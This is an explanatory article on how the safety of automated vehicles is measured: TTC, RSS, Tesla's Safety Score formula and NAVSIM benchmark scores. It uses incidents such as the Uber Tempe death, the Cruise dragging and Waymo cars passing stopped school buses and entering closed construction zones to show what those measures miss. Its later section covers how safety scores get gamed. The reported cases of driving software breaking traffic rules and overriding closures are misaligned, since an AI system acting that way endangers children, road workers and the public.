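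The percentage of time a car keeps a safe distance is a poor basis for grading its driver. Suppose two cars each drive for an hour and spend 36 seconds of it at an unsafe distance, so both score 99 percent. Other drivers cut in front of the first car 18 times, and each time it takes two seconds to restore a safe gap. The second car spends 36 seconds in a row five metres behind a van at 30 m/s. The first car has responded properly every time, while the second has broken the central rule of RSS.

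An analyst needs the order of events to tell whether a manoeuvre caused a danger or the danger was already there. Reimann and colleagues found that their early definitions of a dangerous cut-in or braking manoeuvre matched recordings in which the cars were too close from the start, so they had to add a condition that the scene begins safely.

A margin, such as the actual gap divided by the safe one, measures how far a car has fallen short of the safe distance, but equal margins can lead to crashes of different severity. With guaranteed braking of 6 m/s² and the other values as before, a car at half the safe distance would hit the car ahead at a relative speed of about 10 m/s if both were travelling at 30 m/s, and about 6 m/s if both were travelling at 10 m/s. Averaging margins over a trip is even less informative, because an hour of generous gaps on an empty road can offset a few seconds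 of tailgating, even though a single failure to respond is enough to break the proof.

The margin also depends on the developer's choice of parameters. A car 50 metres behind another at 30 m/s is 11 metres beyond the minimum safe distance if its developer assumes braking of 6 m/s², but 29 metres short of it if the developer assumes 4 m/s².

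## Scores that combine several risk factors

A composite score gives a single result even when the measures it combines conflict, as TTC, headway and required braking do for a car that cuts in. The designer decides how much of one factor makes up for another, and the formula applies that decision to every case.

### Four ways to make one number

Suppose three driving programs have each earned marks from 0 (bad) to 1 (good) for safety margin, progress and comfort.

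| Program | Margin | Progress | Comfort | Average | Product | Worst mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

The average, an equally weighted sum, ranks A above B even though A drives far too close to other cars. A weighted sum trades one factor against another at a fixed rate. Here, a gain of 0.1 in progress always offsets a loss of 0.1 in margin, however little margin is left.

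A ranks last when the marks are multiplied, because a low mark scales down everything else. If A's margin were zero, its product would be zero whatever its other marks. But a gain in one mark can still offset a loss in another as long as none is zero. For example, a program that halves its margin and doubles its progress keeps the same product.

If the score is the worst mark, good marks can't offset a bad one. But this ignores all the other marks, so B and C get the same score, and one faulty reading can decide the result. The marks also have to be on comparable scales, or the harshest scale will usually determine the score.

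The fourth method is regression on past crashes. The analyst collects driving records and crash records, and a computer finds the weights that best predict the crashes. A factor gets a large weight if drivers who show more of it crash more often than drivers who match them on the other factors. The trade-offs between factors now come from data, but a good value on one factor can still offset a bad value on another, because the fitted formula adds or multiplies the factors.

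### Tesla's Safety Score

Tesla rates its owners' driving from 0 to 100 and uses the result to price its own car insurance. Tesla's *Safety Score* describes version 3.0, which the company fitted on more than 26.5 billion miles of driving. The formula first predicts collisions per million miles (the predicted collision frequency, or PCF):

PCF = 0.3278 × 1.2590^HB × 1.0078^AT × 1.0019^UF × 1.1810^FD × 1.0301^LN × 1.0398^ES × 1.0110^UB

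Safety Score = 118.83 − 57.44 × PCF

The table explains the abbreviations, using the version 2.2 definitions in Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*. The last column gives the version 3.0 score of a driver who has that fault at 2 percent and no other faults.

| Factor | What the percentage measures | Score at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking (HB) | Share of braking time (above 0.1 g) spent above 0.3 g | 89.0 |
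| Aggressive turning (AT) | Share of turning time (above 0.2 g) spent above 0.4 g | 99.7 |
| Unsafe following (UF) | Share of time within 3 seconds of the car ahead spent within 1 second, at 50 mph or more | 99.9 |
| Forced disengagement (FD) | 1 if the car locked out its self-driving system because the driver was inattentive, otherwise 0 | 96.6 (if it happened) |
| Late-night driving (LN) | Share of driving time between 11 pm and 4 am, with later hours generally weighted more | 98.8 |
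| Excessive speeding (ES) | Share of driving time above 85 mph, or 20% faster than a nearby car ahead | 98.5 |
| Unbuckled driving (UB) | Share of time above 10 mph without a seat belt | 99.6 |

For a driver with no recorded faults, every exponent is zero, so every multiplier is 1. PCF is 0.3278, and the score is 118.83 − 57.44 × 0.3278 = 100. Hard braking of 2 percent raises PCF to 0.3278 × 1.2590² = 0.520 and lowers the score to 89.0. The 0–100 scale makes it easy to overlook that this 11-point drop represents 59 percent more predicted collisions.

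Because the factors multiply, one fault increases the number of points lost for another. A forced disengagement lowers an otherwise faultless driver's score by 3.4 points, but it lowers the score of the driver with 2 percent hard braking by 5.4. Good results can still offset bad ones, since multiplied factors add on a logarithmic scale. A driver whose hard braking rises by one percentage point can keep the same score by cutting late-night driving by 7.8 points.

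The weight on close following is surprisingly small. A driver who spends half of the measured time within one second of the car ahead still scores 98.1. At 30 m/s, one second is 30 metres, which is too close under RSS even if the car can brake at 6 m/s². The two results can both be right. RSS assumes the worst case, but lead cars seldom brake as hard as they can, and the regression reflects how often drivers who follow closely actually crash. The regression also weights hard braking separately, and that weight may account for some of the danger of following closely.

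### Miles that score 100 by definition

The formula covers manual driving only. Miles driven with FSD, Tesla's supervised driving system, receive a score of 100, and the Tesla app displays a blend:

displayed score = share of miles with FSD × 100 + share of miles without FSD × Safety Score

If the driver who scores 89 uses FSD for 70 percent of miles, the displayed score is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 89 = 96.7. The driver brakes just as hard as before when driving by hand, and the calculation includes nothing about how the car behaved under FSD. For customers on this scheme, the blended score sets the next month's premium, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance*. (How drivers try to raise their scores is a separate matter, covered later.)

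Tesla's evidence for European regulators allows a rough check of whether 100 is a fair score for FSD. The formula converts predicted collisions to points linearly, so a score of 100 corresponds to 0.33 predicted collisions per million miles. These seem to be major collisions. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 0.51 major collisions per million miles in North America in 2025, equivalent to a score of 90. If the formula also counted minor collisions, the average driver would score close to zero.

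With FSD, the major-collision rate was 0.20 per million miles across all roads, by Tesla's counts, so 100 is if anything a modest mark for the fleet as a whole. But the rate was 0.12 on highways and 0.60 on local roads, and 0.60 corresponds to a score of about 85. An owner who uses FSD only on local roads gets the same 100 as one who uses it only on highways, despite a collision rate five times as high. (The manual formula ignores road type too.)

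In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman argued that the comparisons Tesla published in November 2025 had too many flaws to support any useful conclusion. The newer figures at least separate the types of road, but owners still choose when to switch FSD on.

A flat 100 also leaves out differences in how well drivers supervise FSD. The formula penalises a forced disengagement only in the manual part of the score, so the more a driver relies on FSD, the less the score drops when that driver stops watching the road. For a driver who has one day with a forced disengagement in a month, no other faults, and the same mileage every day, the penalty is 3.4 points that day and 0.11 points in the monthly average. If FSD drives 70 percent of the miles, the displayed score drops by 0.03 points.

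### Hard penalties in the NAVSIM score

Researchers who build driving software often use a composite that treats some failures as disqualifying. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a public benchmark in which a program receives sensor data from a recorded drive and plans the next four seconds. A simulator then carries out the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for each scene is

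PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits another road user.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the drivable surface and 0 if it leaves it.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely manage.
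- TTC is 1, or 0 if time-to-collision falls below a threshold at any moment in the four seconds.
- C is comfort, judged by acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes).

*Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that a zero in any term of the formula's product makes the whole score zero, while the terms in its average allow trade-offs, such as between comfort and progress.

TTC is in the half of the score where good results on other measures can offset a bad one. With these weights, a plan that comes dangerously close to another car but is otherwise perfect scores 7/12, or 0.58, the same as a plan that keeps a safe TTC but makes no progress.

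The second version of the benchmark changed that price. Its formula, as *FlowR2A* (2026) sets it out, adds driving direction and traffic lights to the hard penalties, and puts lane keeping and a second comfort check into the average:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

The weight on TTC is still 5, but the total is now 16, so the same near miss scores 11/16, or 0.69. The designers reduced the penalty for a near miss by adding other measures to the score.

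They also added a filter that ignores a violation if the human driver in the recording committed it too. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) sensibly explain that drivers sometimes have to enter the opposite lane briefly to pass an obstacle, and that some apparent violations are labelling errors. But the filter also lets a program repeat the recorded driver's mistakes without penalty.

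### Whose driving set the weights

A fitted score is calibrated, meaning that its predictions match observed crash rates, only for the population that supplied the data. Tesla fitted its formula to Tesla drivers, and there is no reason to expect the same multipliers to hold for lorry drivers or for software. They may not even hold for Tesla drivers on another continent. On local roads, manual drivers had twice the AEB rate in Europe that they had in North America, yet Tesla reports lower collision rates in Europe overall. A formula fitted to the relationship between AEB activations and collisions in North America would probably overestimate the danger in Europe.

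Refitting also changes what the score means. The table compares four versions of Tesla's formula on the same driving. The first version comes from Tesla's *Safety Score Beta*.

| Version | Miles of data | Predicted collisions per million miles at a score of 100 | Score with 2% hard braking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 6 billion | 0.68 | 95.8 |
| 2.1 | 30 billion | 0.50 | 94.4 |
| 2.2 | 22 billion | 0.57 | 88.3 |
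| 3.0 | 26.5 billion | 0.33 | 89.0 |

A faultless driver scores 100 in every version, but the collision rate that a score of 100 represents has halved since the first release. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell whether a driver had improved or Tesla had changed the formula. Version 2.2 also dropped forward collision warnings, the factor closest to a count of near misses. The same update raised the multiplier for hard braking from 1.18 to 1.24, perhaps because hard braking now covers some of what the warnings measured.

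NAVSIM scores depend as much on the choice of scenes as on the formula. A program that holds its speed and direction scores 79 percent on the unfiltered recordings, where much of the driving is straight and steady. When the benchmark's designers removed the easy scenes, the program's score fell to 22 percent. They also removed scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8. In the remaining scenes, the human always has perfect marks for collisions, road-keeping and TTC, because failing any of them would have put the score below 0.8.

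### Value judgments in the weights

Some weights can't be chosen from data alone. Tesla's late-night factor originally began at 10 pm, and Drive Tesla Canada reported that many owners with Tesla insurance complained that this penalised them unfairly. Tesla responded by weighting each hour separately, and later moved the start to 11 pm. A regression can estimate how much more often people crash at 3 am, but someone still has to decide whether a nurse who drives home carefully from a night shift should pay more for insurance.

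Seat belts make crashes less harmful but don't prevent them, so the seat-belt factor probably predicts collisions because careless drivers are less likely to buckle up. A driver who starts wearing a belt and changes nothing else will get a lower predicted collision rate without becoming any less likely to crash. Choosing to predict the number of collisions is a value judgment, since a crash that breaks a wrist and one that kills someone can count the same.

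NAVSIM takes its weights of 5, 5 and 2 from an earlier planner and competition. It defends the choice by noting that the top three entries in its 2024 challenge kept the same order when all the weights were equal. That is useful evidence, but it covers only three entries. Programs that trade safety for progress in different ways are more likely to change places when the weights change.

### What happens to a rare crash

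Averaging scores across scenes can weaken a hard penalty. NAVSIM computes a score for each scene and then averages them, as *PlanWAM* (2026) points out. Progress can't offset hitting a pedestrian in the same scene, but high scores in other scenes can. A program that scores 0.95 in 99 scenes and 0 in the hundredth, where it kills someone, averages 0.94, the same as one that scores 0.94 every time and hits nobody.

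Published results show this kind of trade. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, list the marks of two programs, in percent:

| Program | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | TTC | Progress | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 91.6 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 93.5 |

SafeDrive is better on all three safety marks, and DriveSuprim lost almost three times as many points for at-fault collisions. DriveSuprim still has the higher combined score because it made more progress. On a test set of about 12,000 scenes, a collision mark of 98.6 means at least 170 scenes with an at-fault collision. The scenes are simulated and deliberately difficult, so this isn't a crash rate for the road. But a reader who saw only the combined score of 93.5 wouldn't know about these collisions.

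Tesla's monthly average works similarly. Suppose someone drives the same distance each day, with 29 faultless days and one day of 4 percent hard braking. On that day the predicted collision rate is 2.5 times the minimum and the score is 71.5. The monthly score is 99.1, and the display shows 99.7 if FSD covers 70 percent of the miles.

Averaging is right for pricing because an insurer wants the expected number of collisions over all the miles, and one bad day adds little to that number. But the average is useless for finding out what went wrong on that day.

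The formula doesn't count crashes. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*, reports that a Model Y killed a teacher and mother of five while turning left with the system engaged, according to Tesla's data. Under the version 3.0 rule, miles driven with the system engaged score 100. One death doesn't prove that 100 is too high for the fleet, but the score would stay the same after any number of deaths unless Tesla changed the rule.

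### Why insurers and engineers still want one number

An insurer has to charge each customer a single premium, and an engineer with twenty versions of a program has to choose one to develop further. Both need a ranking, which means weighting the risk factors. If the weights aren't written down, whoever makes the decision has to choose them and may choose differently next time. A published formula at least lets outsiders do the calculations above. The score doesn't have to cover every factor in the decision, either. Tesla also bases premiums on miles driven and the model of car, so its score doesn't need to cover exposure or the cost of repairs.

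A fitted score also has a statistical advantage. Regression can give a useless factor no weight, so a formula with seven factors predicts the data used to fit it at least as well as the same kind of formula with any one of them. It can do worse on new drivers if it fits chance patterns in the sample, but with seven factors and billions of miles that risk is small. It is harder to say whether Tesla's score predicts claims well in practice. Teslarati reports that, according to Tesla, high scorers are substantially less likely to crash, but Tesla designed the score, so its statement is not independent evidence.

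Lemonade, an insurer that doesn't make the cars, also charges less when FSD is on. It cuts its per-mile rate by about 50 percent, citing significantly reduced risk in the data, according to Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026). Tesla's flat score of 100 for FSD miles instead implies a benefit that varies by driver, with 37 percent fewer collisions on those miles for the driver who scores 89 and no reduction for a driver who already scores 100. If careless drivers also supervise FSD carelessly, Tesla's method gives the largest discount to the drivers least likely to achieve the reduction it assumes.

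Wang and colleagues compared a composite with its parts, using eight programs with published results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark in which other traffic reacts to the car. The rank correlation with Bench2Drive (1 would mean identical order) was 0.90 for the NAVSIM composite, 0.83 for progress alone and 0.45 for the collision score alone. The composite put three of the 28 pairs of programs in the wrong order and progress alone put five, so the composite's advantage over progress rests on two pairs. Multiplying just collisions, drivable area and progress did as well as the full formula, since the programs hardly differed in comfort and differed little in TTC.

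In a larger test of 83 planners, Cao and colleagues also found a correlation, of 0.89, between a reduced form of the second NAVSIM score and results in nuPlan, an interactive simulator. But the NAVSIM score began as a faster reimplementation of nuPlan's own composite, so the two agree partly because their formulas reward the same things. Bench2Drive's driving score also rewards completing the route and penalises slow driving, which helps to explain why progress predicted it better than avoiding collisions did. These correlations are good evidence that a composite can pick the program that will do well in a more realistic simulator, but none of the studies tested whether it can pick the one that will injure fewer people.

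## Failures of automated vehicles that the measures do not register

A composite score combines only the measures its designer chose, so a failure that none of them registers leaves the score unchanged. Accident investigations and recall filings describe several such failures. The documents record timings, positions and events. Unless marked otherwise, the values of TTC, PET, RSS checks and composite scores below are reconstructions from these records.

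Engineers built these measures for collisions between moving road users, and such collisions are common. Companies running automated vehicles reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in one 12-month period, according to a California State Assembly background paper. That figure doesn't measure the harm or danger that arises without a crash.

### A pedestrian the software never recognised

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, obtained the car's data. The first three columns of the table come from the NTSB's report, and the last two were reconstructed from the recorded speeds.

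| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Path it predicted for her | TTC from the car's own data | Braking needed to stop short of her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None | 1.8 m/s² |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Infinite | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Infinite | 4.2 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path | 1.4 s | 6.8 m/s² |
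| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | 1.2 s | 8.4 m/s² |

The car detected her early enough for gentle braking to prevent the crash. But Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. It then assumed that she was either stationary or moving with the traffic in the next lane. Neither assumption put her in the car's path, so for about four seconds the car's data gave no finite TTC. An observer who knew her true position and walking speed would have calculated a TTC of about 5.5 seconds at the first detection, falling steadily afterward.

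An RSS check would have had the same problem. The car's data showed no sideways movement by her, so the check would have counted any sideways gap above about 0.2 metres as safe. With her true walking speed, roughly 1.5 m/s, it would have marked the situation as dangerous two to three seconds before impact. PET had no value until the crash, when it became zero. A composite score based on hard braking would have stayed perfect because the car never braked hard. NAVSIM would have scored the scene zero for the collision, but only if somebody had labelled her correctly in the recording.

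The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software was also limited to braking at 7 m/s², building up by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. It could not avoid the collision within those limits, so it planned only a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert. The car hit her at 39 mph. The safety operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

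The same investigation also provides good evidence for collision forecasts. The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and AEB, which were switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The system gave a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. It avoided the collision in 17 runs and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it shows what a forecast can do when perception works, but Volvo's real sensors might not have recognised her that night.

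The earlier records gave no sign of this danger either. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and ten years of crash records for that stretch of road listed no injured pedestrians. During the fatal trip, the software reported no sensor or system failures. Such reports can reveal a failed camera, but here the sensors were working and the software misinterpreted their data.

### Driving on after a collision

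On 2 October 2023, a human-driven vehicle in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then moved again, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause. Exponent's report, described in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, found that the car's system had errors in the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her and the car's own location. Because of these errors, the car kept driving when it should have made an emergency stop.

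TTC would have registered the robotaxi's first impact with the pedestrian, but probably too late to prevent it. She was not on a collision course with the robotaxi until the other vehicle hit her, and TTC would then have dropped abruptly. The result of an RSS check would have changed just as suddenly, and the check might have classed the robotaxi as blameless for the impact if the robotaxi had no room left to stop.

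None of these measures covers what happened after the car and the woman made contact. While they were touching and neither was moving, the gap and the closing speed were both zero, so TTC was 0/0, which is undefined. PET is defined only when one road user leaves a spot before the other arrives. The RSS proof concerns how to avoid contact, and it doesn't cover what a car should do when a person is underneath it. Delta-V, the change of speed in an impact, would be small for a car pulling away slowly, even if it badly injured someone it was dragging.

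A composite score would probably have missed the dragging as well. If the first impact counted as the other driver's fault, NAVSIM's at-fault collision term would stay at 1. If it counted as the robotaxi's fault, the score would already be zero and could fall no further. A crash rate also counts one crash whether the car stays where it is or drives on, although worse injuries could move that crash into a more serious category. (The Tempe car carried its victim too. She came to rest 75 feet from the point of impact, and the operator did not brake until 0.7 seconds after it.)

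The same omission mattered in the dispute that followed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one of the DMV's stated reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging when it met officials the morning after the crash. An external law firm found no intentional deception. But an account that ended with the first impact would have left out the dragging, for which the software was most clearly to blame.

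### Passing stopped school buses

U.S. drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and along its side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation based on a single media report, reasoning that similar incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

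Waymo explained the failure in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software was designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and drive the car on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour, and of no collisions.

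Illegally passing a stopped school bus produces no conflict if no child is near the car's path. The car steers around the bus with room to spare, so TTC is infinite. PET is undefined unless somebody crosses, and the RSS distances are all safe. NAVSIM's formula has no term for school buses but rewards progress. If the benchmark's reference planner would have driven on, a car that waits through the four simulated seconds could score 0.58, while one that drives past scores 1.00.

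The law requires drivers to stop for a stopped school bus because a child may be out of sight. Suppose a car is passing at 11 m/s (40 km/h) and is 8 metres from the front of the bus when a child steps out. TTC is infinite until the child appears, and then it is 0.7 seconds. With a response time of half a second and braking of 8 m/s², the car needs 13 metres to stop. The RSS rule on limited visibility could catch this danger in advance, but only if the developer had programmed the software to assume a child could be behind the bus.

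Waymo pointed out in its filing that the cars could detect and avoid people while passing the school buses. This is a fair reason to think each pass was less dangerous than one by an inattentive driver, but it relies on perception that can fail, as it did in Tempe. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which the car drove on while a student was crossing. TTC or PET might have registered that encounter, depending on the distances, but a count of near misses would still have left out most of the violations.

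The citations should be counted per stopped school bus the cars met, but the filing doesn't give the number of those buses. The 12 citations came in about seven weeks, or some 14 million miles, which makes 0.8 per million miles, but the cars drove nearly all those miles with no stopped school bus in sight.

Waymo updated every affected car by 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped correctly and prompted a remote human assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A log of the car's driving would show a correct stop followed by a smooth departure, because the mistake was the assistant's. Five other vehicles passed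 the same bus while it was stopped, so human drivers break this rule too. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the software fix was adequate. It said that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo reported the fix complete. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Schools were open for much of that time, so this is some evidence of improvement, but a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and acts on it.

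Some hazards involve no other road user. On faster roads, Waymo's cars could slow for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and a car that enters deep water can lose control. TTC and PET can't be calculated in this case because both need a second road user. The projected-outline version of TTC, which includes obstacles and road edges, could cover a flood only if the software classed the water as an obstacle.

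### Danger passed to other road users

A car can also protect itself in ways that endanger or delay others. Suppose an automated car travelling at 15 m/s brakes at 6 m/s² for a plastic bag. The driver 15 metres behind, travelling at the same speed, reacts after 1.2 seconds and brakes equally hard. That driver needs an 18-metre gap to avoid a collision, so the second car hits the first at 6 m/s (22 km/h).

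The automated car has no vehicle ahead of it, so its TTC in that direction stays infinite. TTC for the car behind falls, but an analyst who calculates it may record the conflict against that car's driver. RSS also assigns responsibility to the following driver, because 6 m/s² is within the braking limit for a leading car in its standard example. NAVSIM would not normally count a rear-end collision of this kind as the braking car's fault, though the car might lose some points for comfort.

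Uber's records show that its test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. This is consistent with unexpected braking but doesn't establish it, because human-driven cars are rear-ended too. To find out, an analyst would need to know how hard each Uber car had braked, whether it had a reason to, and how often human-driven cars were rear-ended on the same roads.

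A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane and stays there can cause harm without hitting anything. If an ambulance waits behind it, both vehicles are stationary, so TTC is infinite and there is no RSS violation. PET is undefined while the robotaxi remains there. A composite score may penalize the robotaxi's own lack of progress, but it has no term for the delay to the patient in the ambulance. NAVSIM could not simulate that delay, because its other vehicles only replay their recorded movements.

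In April 2026, California's DMV adopted rules that address this risk (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Operators must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and emergency officials can order automated vehicles out of an active emergency zone, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. The rules show that officials take obstruction seriously, but they are not evidence of how often it happens.

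In November 2026, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If the car kept enough sideways clearance, overtaking would have left TTC infinite, satisfied RSS and improved a progress score. But police slow traffic like this to protect people or clear a hazard ahead, which none of those measures takes into account. One of the two recalls concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

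### One fault in every car

On 19 April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in five incidents. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

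Driving in a closed lane can look unusually safe by the standard measures. Until the car reaches the workers or their equipment, the lane ahead is empty, so TTC is infinite, headway is long and the car easily keeps the minimum distances RSS requires. PET is undefined if nobody crosses the car's path. If the map does not show the closure, the lane also counts as drivable, so the car could get full marks for road-keeping and high marks for progress in a composite score. The score would fall only if the car came close to someone or something in the work zone, possibly at freeway speed.

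An average can also hide how widespread a defect is. Counting one earlier event in Phoenix, the filing lists 13 entries into construction zones in a fleet of 3,871 affected vehicles. Waymo estimated that all of these vehicles had the defect, though a rate of about one event per 300 vehicles could suggest that only a few did. There were 13 events because that many cars met the conditions that triggered the defect.

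The events were also far from independent. If 13 unrelated events had fallen at random from 11 April to 18 May, the chance of seven or more landing on the same day would have been less than one in a million. Human drivers also make mistakes at the same confusing junction, but they differ in eyesight, attention and experience. Cars with the same software are much more likely to repeat one another's mistake when they meet the same cones.

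This makes the usual margin of error too small. For 13 independent events, it is 1.96 × √13, or about ±7. When events come in groups, the squares of the group sizes replace the count under the root. Treating each day's events as one group gives

1.96 × √(1² + 5² + 7²) = 1.96 × √75 ≈ ±17

This estimate is crude because it uses only three groups, but the margin is larger than the count, so 13 events are a poor basis for predicting how many will occur in the next few weeks.

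Pooling miles across software releases also hides such faults. Waymo's cars passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025. The release that caused the school-bus fault was then in wide use for about nine weeks. The cars drove some 18 million miles in that time, roughly an eighth of their total by mid-November. A rate covering the whole record would therefore make violations caused by that release appear nearly eight times rarer than they were while it was in use.

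An average also gives the same value to risks that a regulator would want to treat differently. Two imaginary fleets of 4,000 cars show this. In the first, each car has an independent chance of 1 in 4,000 of a serious crash each year. In the second, there are no crashes unless a faulty update goes out, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause 1,000 serious crashes. Both fleets average one serious crash a year. But the second has a 99 percent chance of going ten years without one, so its record would probably look perfect until a faulty update caused 1,000 serious crashes, which could overwhelm the local hospitals.

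Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction can reach every car within days. Waymo finished updating its driverless cars for construction zones on 29 June 2026, but Rivers counts eight more incidents involving closed lanes from 1 October to 6 November, and another three on 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) report that three cars entered the same closure on Highway 101 on 5 November.

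The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an imminent hazard to public safety. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its markets, the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California. Waymo's new recall covers all 4,488 of its vehicles, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. The company said that none of the incidents in the recall had caused a collision or injury, so a crash rate would have given the DMV no reason to act.

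## How safety scores are gamed

What a safety measure misses matters more when people benefit from a better score, because they may raise the score without reducing the harm it stands for. This is gaming, whether or not anyone intends it. Vice's *Tesla Rolls Out Janky Safety Score for Beta Testing Wannabes* connected Tesla's driver score with Goodhart's law, which began as an observation about monetary policy in the 1970s. The law's best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

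### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, described four ways in which this happens.

Noise can improve a safety score without any gain in safety. Suppose a developer tests twenty equally safe versions of its software, driving each far enough to expect ten near misses. By luck alone, the best of the twenty will typically have about five. If the developer picks that version and tests it again over the same distance, it should have about ten.

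The relation between a score and safety can also fail at the extremes. Among ordinary drivers, those who keep TTC long are probably safer. But a car that only maximised its lowest TTC to the vehicle ahead could stop in its lane on a motorway, where traffic could hit it from behind.

A third possibility is that changing the measure does not change the harm. AEB activations fall when there are fewer near misses, but they also fall if an engineer sets AEB to brake later. Near misses then continue, and some become crashes.

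Finally, there may be an adversary, someone who tries to change the score for a purpose other than safety. A driver who wants early access to new software, for example, has a reason to raise their safety score even if their driving gets no safer. Repeating the test on fresh miles removes most of the noise but doesn't correct for gaming, because a driver who has learned the scoring rules will score just as well the second time.

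### Yellow lights and Tesla's Safety Score

In September 2021, Tesla began using its Safety Score to decide which owners could try a test version of FSD. *Tesla Safety Score* (Loveday, 2021) reported that owners with a score of 100 would probably get it first, followed by those with 99 and 98. One of the score's five factors was hard braking, the share of braking time spent above 0.3 g. A driver could therefore avoid losing points by driving through a yellow light instead of stopping firmly.

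Within days, one owner said in a post reproduced in Jalopnik's *Tesla Is Now Ranking Drivers With A 'Safety Score'* that he had reached a score of 95 by running yellow lights, rolling through stop signs, not braking for a cyclist who crossed against the red, and circling the block before going home. Another replied that he was now driving through yellow lights too. The article says the owners may have been joking, and a few posts can't show how common this was.

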